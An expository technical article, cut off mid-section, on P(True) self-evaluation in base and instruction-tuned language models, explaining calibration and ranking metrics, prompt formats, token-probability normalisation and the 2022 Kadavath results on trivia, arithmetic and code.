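# P(True) self-evaluation in base and RLHF language models on held-out tasks

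## What P(True) is and how its accuracy is scored

P(True) is the probability that a language model gives to the word "True" when asked whether an answer it has just produced is correct. Researchers use it as a measure of the model's confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and illustrated it with a quiz question. The model reads "Who was the first president of the United States?" and answers George Washington. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, offer the options True and False, and read off the probability of each. If a model wrongly named James Monroe as the third president, instead of Thomas Jefferson, P(True) should ideally be low.

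P(True) is easy to confuse with the probability of the answer itself. A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability in the light of those before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer,

$$P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. That number depends on wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the available probability splits between them, so either phrasing may look doubtful even when the fact is not. With P(True) the answer is fixed and only its correctness is open. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a separate output, P(IK), for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question before it has proposed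 anything.

### Why anyone wants the number

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three dates, in July, June and January. The birthday is in autumn, and nothing in the replies marked them as guesses. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. On most benchmarks a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A system whose answer is right with probability $p$ can then expect

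$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ an error costs one point, at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. The scheme presupposes a usable estimate of $p$ for the answer at hand, and P(True) is one candidate for that estimate.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, illustrate why calibration matters with two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model gives low confidence to its errors, a user can check only those answers. If the other doesn't, the user must check everything or nothing. Calibration matters more when no person reads the output, because a chain of AI agents can carry an overconfident mistake from one step into the next. They also looked through the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,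 and found no calibration figures in any. Outside researchers therefore have to measure calibration themselves, and because they need access to a model's probabilities, they tend to work with models whose weights are public.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues text and only incidentally answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and an executive order. A tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

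Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a base model into a tuned one. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on requests paired with good responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors write such responses for InstructGPT, an early and influential tuned model, and used about 13,000 prompts for this step (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

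Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead of written examples. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) then adjusts the language model to increase the predicted reward of its outputs, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward applies to whole responses, and the standard procedure does not include a score for the probability that the model gives to "True".

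*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The training data are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preference with a check on the result, such as whether a sum is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one algorithm for this.

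Developers usually combine several of these methods, so a gap between a base model and its released "instruct" version is evidence about their combined effect, and only sometimes about the effect of RLHF. The 2022 experiments on P(True) used only base models. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined the calibration of RLHF models in a separate experiment.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways that have surprisingly little to do with each other. One is calibration, the agreement between the numbers and the facts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition, which for P(True) reads

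$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid P(\text{True}) = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Of a hundred answers that score 0.8, eighty should be right. This is a property of a collection of answers, never of a single one. In a finite sample hardly any two answers get exactly the same score, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error is

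$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average score. Zero is perfect.

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) do the same, with ten intervals, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also use ten bins but put the same number of predictions into each. This difference alone means that the ECEs in the 2022 and 2026 papers are not quite the same quantity.

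The other virtue is discrimination: whether right answers score above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their scores $s^+$ and $s^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-).$$

A perfect ordering gets an AUROC of 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, include half credit for ties in their version. Without it, a scorer that gave every answer the same number would get 0. They call the property AUROC measures "ranking" and keep "discrimination" for measures that depend on a cut-off. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUROC the same.

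The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a group of answers is right with probability $q$ and every answer gets the same P(True) score $r$. The expected Brier score is $q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2$, which rearranges to $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest when $r$ equals the true probability $q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

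### Ten answers, six of them right

Take a model that answers ten trivia questions and gets six right, and compare some ways of scoring those answers.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 for the six right, 0.89 for the four wrong | 0.36 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.76 for the six right, 0.63 for the four wrong | 0.40 | 1 | 0.19 |

If every answer gets a score of 0.6, all ten fall into one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero. All $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. These scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish the four wrong answers from the six right ones.

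With scores of 0.99 for the six right answers and 0.89 for the four wrong ones, all 24 pairs are in the right order, but the scores are badly calibrated. The right answers are off by only 0.01 and the wrong ones by 0.89, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.89 \approx 0.36$ and the Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.01^2 + 0.4 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.32$. A cut-off at 0.9 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake, but someone would have to know to put it there. Under the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with $t = 0.5$, the model would answer all ten questions and score six points minus four. A constant score of 0.6 gives the same two points, so the perfect ordering adds nothing under this scheme until someone corrects the scores or moves the threshold.

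What makes the second case better than it looks is that it can be repaired. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the standard way to split a Brier score into three parts. Suppose $n_k$ of the $N$ answers have the score $s_k$, a fraction $a_k$ of those are right, and the overall accuracy is $a$. The Brier score is then $R - S + U$, with

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k - a_k)^2, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - a)^2, \qquad U = a(1-a).$$

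$R$ is the reliability (lower is better), $S$ is the resolution, and $U$ is the uncertainty, which depends only on the accuracy.

For the constant scorer this gives $0 - 0 + 0.24$. For the scorer with 0.99 and 0.89 it gives roughly $0.32 - 0.24 + 0.24$. All of the second scorer's loss is in the reliability term, and relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.89 as 0 would remove it. Relabelling cannot help the constant scorer, because it gives every answer the same score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) has a simpler example, a forecast of one half that is perfectly calibrated but discards the information that would separate the cases.

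The last row of the table shows scores partly corrected by temperature scaling, a common method that divides the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ by one constant. Dividing by 4 turns 0.99 into 0.76 and 0.89 into 0.63. The Brier score falls to 0.19, which is about as low as any single constant can bring it here, since a score above one half stays above one half. The ECE rises, however, because the correction shrinks the large gap on the wrong answers but opens a new one on the right answers, and ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps while the Brier score adds up their squares. Whether a method "improves calibration" may therefore depend on which of the two metrics a paper reports.

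The constant scorer gives a general benchmark. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right and every answer gets the score $p$, the ECE is 0 and the Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A constant prediction equal to the share of right answers gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the answers are right, 0.09 when nine in ten are, and just under 0.05 when only one in twenty is. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy. On a hard coding task, a weak model can get an excellent score by calling everything false, as Kadavath and colleagues point out about their smaller models. Tuning often changes accuracy, so comparisons of base and tuned models have the same problem. If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the constant prediction's score drops from 0.24 to 0.16, and a tuned model's Brier score can improve by as much even if the model is no better at judging its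 own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense use a different set-up, in which the model judges each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in turn. Exactly a quarter of the judged answers are then right, so the constant prediction scores 0.1875 whatever the model's accuracy.

Small samples can also distort ECE. In the example above, ten equal-count bins would hold one answer each. Each bin's accuracy would then be either 0 or 1, so the constant scorer's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.48. Real test sets are larger, but bins with few answers inflate ECE in the same way.

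### Three meanings of "held-out"

A good score on a held-out task is more informative than one on a familiar task, but researchers use "held-out" to describe at least three experimental setups.

A task can be held out from the tuning of the weights, which means that neither its questions nor close relatives of them were in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues controlled InstructGPT's training data, so they could arrange something like this by taking test prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. For most released models, nobody outside the developer can confirm that a task was held out. The popular mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH come with training sets, which developers can use for tuning, and Lambert notes that the leading laboratories do not disclose which benchmarks they reserve for testing. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data by accident,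 when a web scrape picks them up or users paste them into a chatbot. The team behind Tülu 3 searched popular open datasets for runs of eight words or tokens in common with test questions, and found overlaps between UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the question set TruthfulQA. Researchers without access to the training data can instead reword a benchmark and see whether performance drops, but Lambert warns that a drop does not confirm contamination, which is "difficult to prove".

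A task can also be held out from the prompt, where researchers often place a few solved examples before the question to be judged. In their few-shot tests, Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test evaluation itself, so each question came with others from the same task. The examples do not change the model's weights, but they show the format of the task and may indicate how often the proposed answers are right. Knowing that rate is most of what it takes to get a low ECE. Good calibration under these conditions is therefore weaker evidence that the model would be well calibrated on a task with no labelled examples.

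Finally, a task can be held out from the data used to fit a correction such as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues fit their corrections on a "hold-out validation set", but they assume that it comes from the same distribution as the test set, so only the questions are new. A harder test is to fit the correction on trivia and apply it to arithmetic. Calibration on one task may not carry over to another. For example, if the constant scorer still assigns 0.6 to every answer on a task where only 30% of the answers are right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3, and its Brier score is 0.30 against a benchmark of 0.21.

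An experiment can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, if someone fits a correction on trivia and tests it on GSM8K, the task is held out from the correction, even if the developer trained the model on thousands of GSM8K problems.

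## How the True/False question is put to a model and read off

A P(True) score requires two passes through the same model. On the first pass, the model answers a question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled these answers at temperature 1, which means picking each token at random with the probability the model gives it. At temperature 0, the model would always pick its most probable token, so repeated attempts would be identical. For trivia or arithmetic, the answer is a name or a number. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it is the whole written solution, and for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it is code.

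For the second pass the researchers paste the sample into a new prompt. With a different question in place of theirs, it looks like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt ends where a label should come next. The researchers read the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the continuation, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The probability of "(A)" is P(True). The researchers separately check whether each answer is right, then use the P(True) scores and the results of those checks to compute ECE, AUROC and the Brier score.

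The True/False format grew out of earlier experiments in the same study. On multiple-choice questions, the models were less well calibrated when they had to write out an option in full than when they could answer with a letter. Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could reject all the other answers. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt did not help. Asking True or False about one answer at a time avoids the need for that option.

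Lettered options may also bias P(True), because True is always option (A). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, cite several studies in which language models favour option A whatever it contains. Such a bias would raise P(True) for right and wrong answers alike, which would damage calibration but might leave the ranking of answers intact.

Many later studies drop the letters. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, has the model answer with the word "True" or "False", and compares a plain wording of the question with one that presents the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the change of wording moved AUROC by at most 0.026 in any of five models. On TruthfulQA, it mattered more for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.620 with the audit wording and 0.548 with the plain one, but the score of the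 larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed. A difference of a few hundredths of AUROC between two studies of small models may therefore be due entirely to the opening sentence of the prompt.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues mostly used one of two prompts. The fixed prompt contains six solved examples that they wrote by hand, two each of arithmetic, general knowledge and filling in a blank. Three of the proposed answers are true and three are false. It was the first prompt they tried, and they did not optimise it. The other, a "20-shot" prompt, contains twenty solved examples from the task under test.

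The paper calls results with the fixed prompt "zero-shot" because none of the prompt's six examples comes from the task under test. Its finding that zero-shot P(True) is poorly calibrated therefore applies to a model given six solved examples. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use no examples. They ask whether the answer is correct and instruct the model to reply only Yes or No.

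With the fixed prompt, typical answers scored close to 0.5, whatever their real chance of being right. Twenty examples improved calibration a good deal but did much less for AUROC. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the examples do nothing except indicate how often proposed answers are right. If a model's scores suit a share $\pi_0$ of right answers and the real share is $\pi_1$, Bayes' rule corrects each score $p$ to a new score $p'$ by adding a constant to its log-odds:

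$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Half the proposed answers in the fixed prompt are right. On a task where the model gets only one in twenty right, the constant added to the log-odds is about −2.9, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.05 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.17. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, while ECE and the Brier score improve. Twenty random examples are enough to roughly estimate how often the model is right. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Real examples also show what counts as a correct answer, which could improve the ranking too, but the 2022 results suggest that this matters less.

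Examples in the prompt can also bias a model's answers. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-chat survey questions with a sample question whose answer was "C". Judged by its first token, the model chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they replaced the example with an instruction to start with a single letter. The examples in the fixed prompt are split evenly between true and false, which offers some protection against this kind of copying, although the last two both end in "(B)".

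The twenty examples came from the test set, so the prompt included examples from the tasks even though the tasks were not used in training. To get the same calibration on a new task, a user would first need twenty of the model's answers to it, already marked as correct or incorrect. The fixed prompt is closer to the situation of a user with a new task, especially for code and GSM8K, which none of its examples resemble. It does contain examples similar to arithmetic, trivia and Lambada, a test in which the model supplies a missing word.

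On code and GSM8K, the fixed prompt did better on one measure, the accuracy of answers that scored above 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that answer length may be the reason. But the 20-shot prompt had the best Brier scores on every task. These results are compatible because the accuracy measure depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, while the Brier score depends on how far each score is from the outcome. The fixed prompt may be a reasonable choice for discarding doubtful programs, but the 20-shot prompt is better when a user needs a probability.

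### Showing the model its other attempts

In another version of the prompt, the model sees several of its own answers before it judges one of them. Kadavath and colleagues drew five samples at temperature 1, listed them as brainstormed ideas, and then asked about a single one:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Canberra
Sydney
Canberra
Melbourne
Canberra
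Possible Answer: Sydney
Is the possible answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The possible answer is:
```

Unlike a single answer, the list shows what the model tends to produce when it tries again. Here Sydney came up once and Canberra three times. Kadavath and colleagues note that this resembles self-consistency, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. In their version, the model reads the samples itself, with no outside program counting votes, and can combine them with whatever else it has learned about the question.

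In the fixed prompt, the proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas in each of the three true examples, but only once in each of the three false ones. For instance, the sum 33 + 4 comes with three ideas of 37, one of 40 and one of 36, and the proposed answer, 37, is true. The product 33 × 849 comes with five different numbers, and the proposed one is false. A model could label all six examples correctly by counting repetitions, without doing any arithmetic. Some of the benefit of comparison samples may therefore come from counting repetitions rather than from better judgement of the answer itself. Separating the two would require examples in which the most common answer is wrong.

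Comparison samples clearly improved self-evaluation on the short-answer tasks (arithmetic, trivia and Lambada) but helped less on HumanEval and GSM8K. If the model judges an answer by counting how many samples match it, that would explain this pattern, since two correct programs rarely match line for line and repetition is hard to see in long solutions. Another of the 2022 experiments supports this explanation. Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict which problems a model could solve from how varied its answers were. On HumanEval this worked less well as the models grew, because larger models often wrote many different correct programs. Long answers also increase the compute the method needs, as each judgement requires four extra solutions and a prompt long enough to hold them.

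*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) still uses this format, adapted to models that call software functions, so the answer being judged is a function call. In the solved example, the task is to compute 19/53, and the prompt lists four brainstormed calls to a division function. The correct call has 19 as the numerator, while the incorrect one swaps the two numbers. Because the prompt follows a chat format, it adds an instruction to respond with A or B only. The researchers also write the start of the model's reply ("The possible answer is:") so that the letter is the natural next token.

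### From token probabilities to a score

A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so "True" and "False" together may get much less than 1. Researchers handle the remainder differently. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) ignores it and takes the raw probability that the first generated token is "True". *TokUR* (2025) divides that probability by the sum for "True" and "False". Xie and colleagues do the same with their two words:

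$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

Let $m$ be the total probability of the two words, so that the raw score is $m\hat{c}$. If $m$ is the same for every answer, normalising doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. If $m$ varies, the order can change. Suppose the model assigns 0.03 to Yes and 0.01 to No for one answer, with the rest on words such as "The" or "Sure", and 0.30 to Yes and 0.60 to No for another. The raw score ranks the second answer higher, at 0.30 against 0.03, but the normalised score ranks the first higher, at 0.75 against 0.33. The normalised ranking is surely better, because Yes is more probable than No only for the first answer.

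Spelling causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "True", "true" and " True" with a leading space as separate items. Phalod adds up the probabilities of the common variants on each side before comparing them. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of "True" tokens and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of "False" tokens, the score is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}} P(v) + \sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} P(v)}.$$

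Phalod writes this equivalently as a logistic function of the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. Suppose " True" gets 0.30, " true" 0.15, " False" 0.35 and " false" 0.05. Counting only the capitalised forms gives 0.46, while pooling raises the score above one half, to 0.53. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) pools five spellings of each word and drops any that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, because such a spelling has no single probability to read. The spelling that fits best may also depend on whether the prompt ends with a space. Phalod's prompt has one after "Answer:", while the prompt in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* has none. Pooling makes the score less dependent on such details.

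Xie and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation on AUROC in five models. Averaged over seven tasks, it raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-4B from 0.538, barely better than guessing, to 0.748, but that of GLM-4-9B only from 0.791 to 0.792. These averages only partly measure self-evaluation, because in four of the tasks the model picks a label, such as the topic of a news article, and the score is the probability of that label. The model judges its own answer only in GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. The table gives the change in AUROC on those three tasks and on average.

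| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with documents | Average of all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.001 | +0.255 | +0.303 | +0.210 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.004 | +0.117 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.116 | +0.019 | +0.007 | +0.051 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.004 | +0.013 | 0.000 | +0.011 |
| GLM-4-9B | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.001 |

For self-evaluation alone, normalisation made a large difference to Gemma-3-4B on trivia and a moderate one to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. It had hardly any effect elsewhere, and almost all of Gemma-3-12B's average gain comes from the labelling tasks. But normalising takes no extra computation, and on these three tasks it never lowered AUROC by more than 0.003.

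The normalised score can lose information when low-probability tokens are left out. Xie and colleagues retrieved only the twenty most probable tokens and set the probabilities of all others to zero. If "Yes" is among the twenty but "No" is not, the score is exactly 1, so it can't rank such answers against each other. If neither word is among them, the formula divides zero by zero.

Xie and colleagues also report that normalisation leaves ECE about the same, but Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found large changes. They tested five tuned models on five datasets with five prompts each, using the probability of the chosen answer label instead of P(True). Normalising changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of the 125 combinations. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ECE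 was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. This is possible only if the model was right about nine times in ten while the raw probability of its label was close to zero. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. Xie and colleagues ask for only Yes or No, while one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompts asks the model to reason step by step, so the reply often begins with "The" or "Let" instead of an answer label.

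### Why chat models need more care

A base model prompted with twenty examples, each ending in "(A)" or "(B)", has a clear pattern to continue. A chat model has also learned habits of reply, so it may begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", explain itself first, or refuse. These habits can be strong. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on GSM8K problems, the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. The base version spread its probability more evenly. If a tuned model's most likely first token is neither True nor False, P(True) has to be calculated from the tiny probability left over.

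Tuned models can also put less probability on other words than their base versions do. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) measured the total probability on the valid answers in problems with a fixed set of options, such as red or blue. The total was higher for tuned models than for their base versions in nearly every comparison. A chat model can put almost all its probability on the two permitted words when it follows the requested format, and almost none there when the prompt is looser. This makes raw scores from chat models hard to compare across prompts, which is a good reason to report $m$ alongside the normalised score.

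Normalisation cannot correct a mismatch between a model's first token and its full reply. Wang and colleagues compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the full reply. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the two disagreed on 51% of questions for Llama-2-7B-chat, whose accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by full text. For Mixtral 8x7B, they disagreed on only 9%. Normalisation would not have reduced the disagreement, because dividing the letters' probabilities by their sum does not change which letter ranks first. These models date from 2023, and larger ones in the same family did better, but the problem is general. The normalised score reflects the answer a model would give immediately, which may be a poor guide to the final answer of a model that nearly always reasons first.

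Karmakar and Chatterjee tested a way around this on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning but graded the first character of the reply, average accuracy fell from about 80% to 14%. It returned to 81% when they kept the same reasoning, added "Final answer:" at the end, and allowed the model to output only an option letter. The same approach would mean reading P(True) after the model has finished reasoning, though the score would then depend on both the new reasoning and the proposed answer.

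*Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves out the chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, so its tuned models receive the same plain text as a base model would. This makes tuned and base models easier to compare, but it is not how people use a chat model. A researcher who keeps the template also has to decide whether to put the proposed answer in the user's message or the model's, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this choice changes the score.

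## How pretrained models judge their own answers on trivia, arithmetic, code and reading

Kadavath and colleagues ran their P(True) experiments on four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were base models trained on 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of them code. The team left out smaller models because they did badly on many of the tests. Each model answered questions from five tasks (trivia, arithmetic, passages with a missing word, GSM8K and HumanEval) and then judged its answers. Larger models judged better in almost every case. Answers that the 52B model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The paper presents its P(True) results in charts rather than tables, so the sizes of these effects are harder to state than their direction.

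The models had already done well on an easier test, in which Kadavath and colleagues showed them multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, each once with the correct option and once with a random wrong one. The 52B model's True/False probabilities were well calibrated except at the extremes, where they were overconfident. A model's own wrong answers are harder to judge because the model already assigned them a high probability, whereas a random wrong option can be implausible. The easier test also had equal numbers of true and false items. With a model's own answers, the share that is true varies by task and model, and calibrated scores have to reflect that.

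### Trivia and missing words

Even the smaller models answered enough TriviaQA and Lambada questions correctly for their calibration to be meaningful. Lambada tests whether a model has followed a passage. In one example, a man introduces himself to a woman, who says her name is Ana and then rebuffs him. The passage ends with "said" and a blank, which the model must fill with her name, given only in the earlier lines.

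With the fixed prompt, the 52B model's right and wrong answers had visibly different score distributions. Calibration with this prompt improved with model size in most cases but was still poor at 52B. With the 20-shot prompt, the Brier score on these two tasks also improved with model size.

The grading of TriviaQA limits how accurate any judge can appear. Kadavath and colleagues graded each answer by string comparison with the reference, so a correct answer in unexpected wording may be marked wrong. If this happened to one correct answer in twenty, a perfect judge would appear to be mistaken on 5% of the answers it accepted.

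### Arithmetic

The arithmetic questions range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to products of three-digit numbers, such as 423 times 740. With the fixed prompt, almost all of the 52B model's answers scored above 0.5, right or wrong. The right answers still tended to score higher, so the ranking is useful, but a cut-off at 0.5 removes almost no answers, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.99 and 0.89.

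A high AUROC on arithmetic is also less impressive than it looks, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Suppose half of them are easy and the model gets 95% of those right, while the other half are hard and it gets 5% right. A judge could ignore the answers altogether and give 0.95 to every easy question and 0.05 to every hard one. Its AUROC would be

$$0.95^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05) = 0.95,$$

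and its calibration would be perfect. The 2022 paper itself gives a reason to take this seriously: P(IK), which never sees an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.987 on arithmetic after training that included such problems. An AUROC that pools answers to different questions therefore can't show that a model has checked a sum. For that, one would have to compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

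### GSM8K and code

On GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic, the smaller models got almost every question wrong, and their calibration looks good for the trivial reason that they can call every answer false. The 20-shot prompt makes this easy. If a model solves 2% of problems, there is about a two-in-three chance that all twenty example answers in the prompt are wrong ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). A model that continues the pattern then gives every new answer a P(True) near zero.

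This is also why the Brier scores on these three tasks did not improve with size the way one might expect. The smallest models already scored close to the best possible.

A model that calls every answer false gets an AUROC of only 0.5, but AUROC is unreliable when few answers are right. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that solves 2% of them writes about three correct programs in a single run. With three right answers and 161 wrong ones, the AUROC of a score unrelated to correctness would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.17. Sampling more programs per problem helps somewhat, though the correct ones may all come from the same few problems. The evidence on code therefore comes mainly from the larger models, whose programs were correct substantially more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

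On GSM8K, the model judges a whole written solution, but the usual grading checks only the final number. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, so a model that gives it a lower P(True) because of the fault scores worse.

### Does judging improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, but their answers were always harder to judge. These two effects oppose each other when models judge their own answers. The improvement in judging was the stronger effect, so AUROC still rose with model size. The prompt does not say who wrote an answer, so a base model can tell its own answers from another model's only by the text.

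Smaller models' answers may be easier to judge because their mistakes are cruder. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a larger experiment in which fifteen models checked solutions from fifteen models, also found that the checkers caught weak models' errors more often. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. The choice of questions could also explain part of the 2022 result. If a small model gets only single-digit sums right, a judge can do well on its answers by recognising which questions are easy. This shortcut fails on questions of medium difficulty, which a larger model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

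From the size trends, Kadavath and colleagues inferred that verification improves faster than generation. Part of their evidence is the accuracy of answers scoring above 0.5, which pulled further ahead of overall accuracy as models grew. Unfortunately, this gap can widen without any improvement in judgement. Let $a$ be the overall accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that score above 0.5 and $f$ the share of wrong answers that do. The accuracy among the answers above 0.5 is

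$$a' = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

The table applies one fixed judge, with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, to models of different accuracy.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy above 0.5 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 30% | 63% | 33 |
| 60% | 86% | 26 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

If accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5% to 30% across a family of models, the gap would almost triple even with the same judge. The ratio $t/f$ would be a better measure, since it goes up only if the judge separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

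The cross-evaluation is better evidence because a higher share of correct answers does not by itself change AUROC. It supports the narrower claim that judges improved faster than the answers became harder to judge. It cannot show that judging improved faster than answering, because a rise in AUROC from 0.7 to 0.8 and a rise in accuracy from 20% to 40% have no common scale.

### Sample loss and the variety of answers

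The simplest alternative to P(True) is to look at how probable the model found its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues took the answer at temperature 0 and computed its average loss per token,

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

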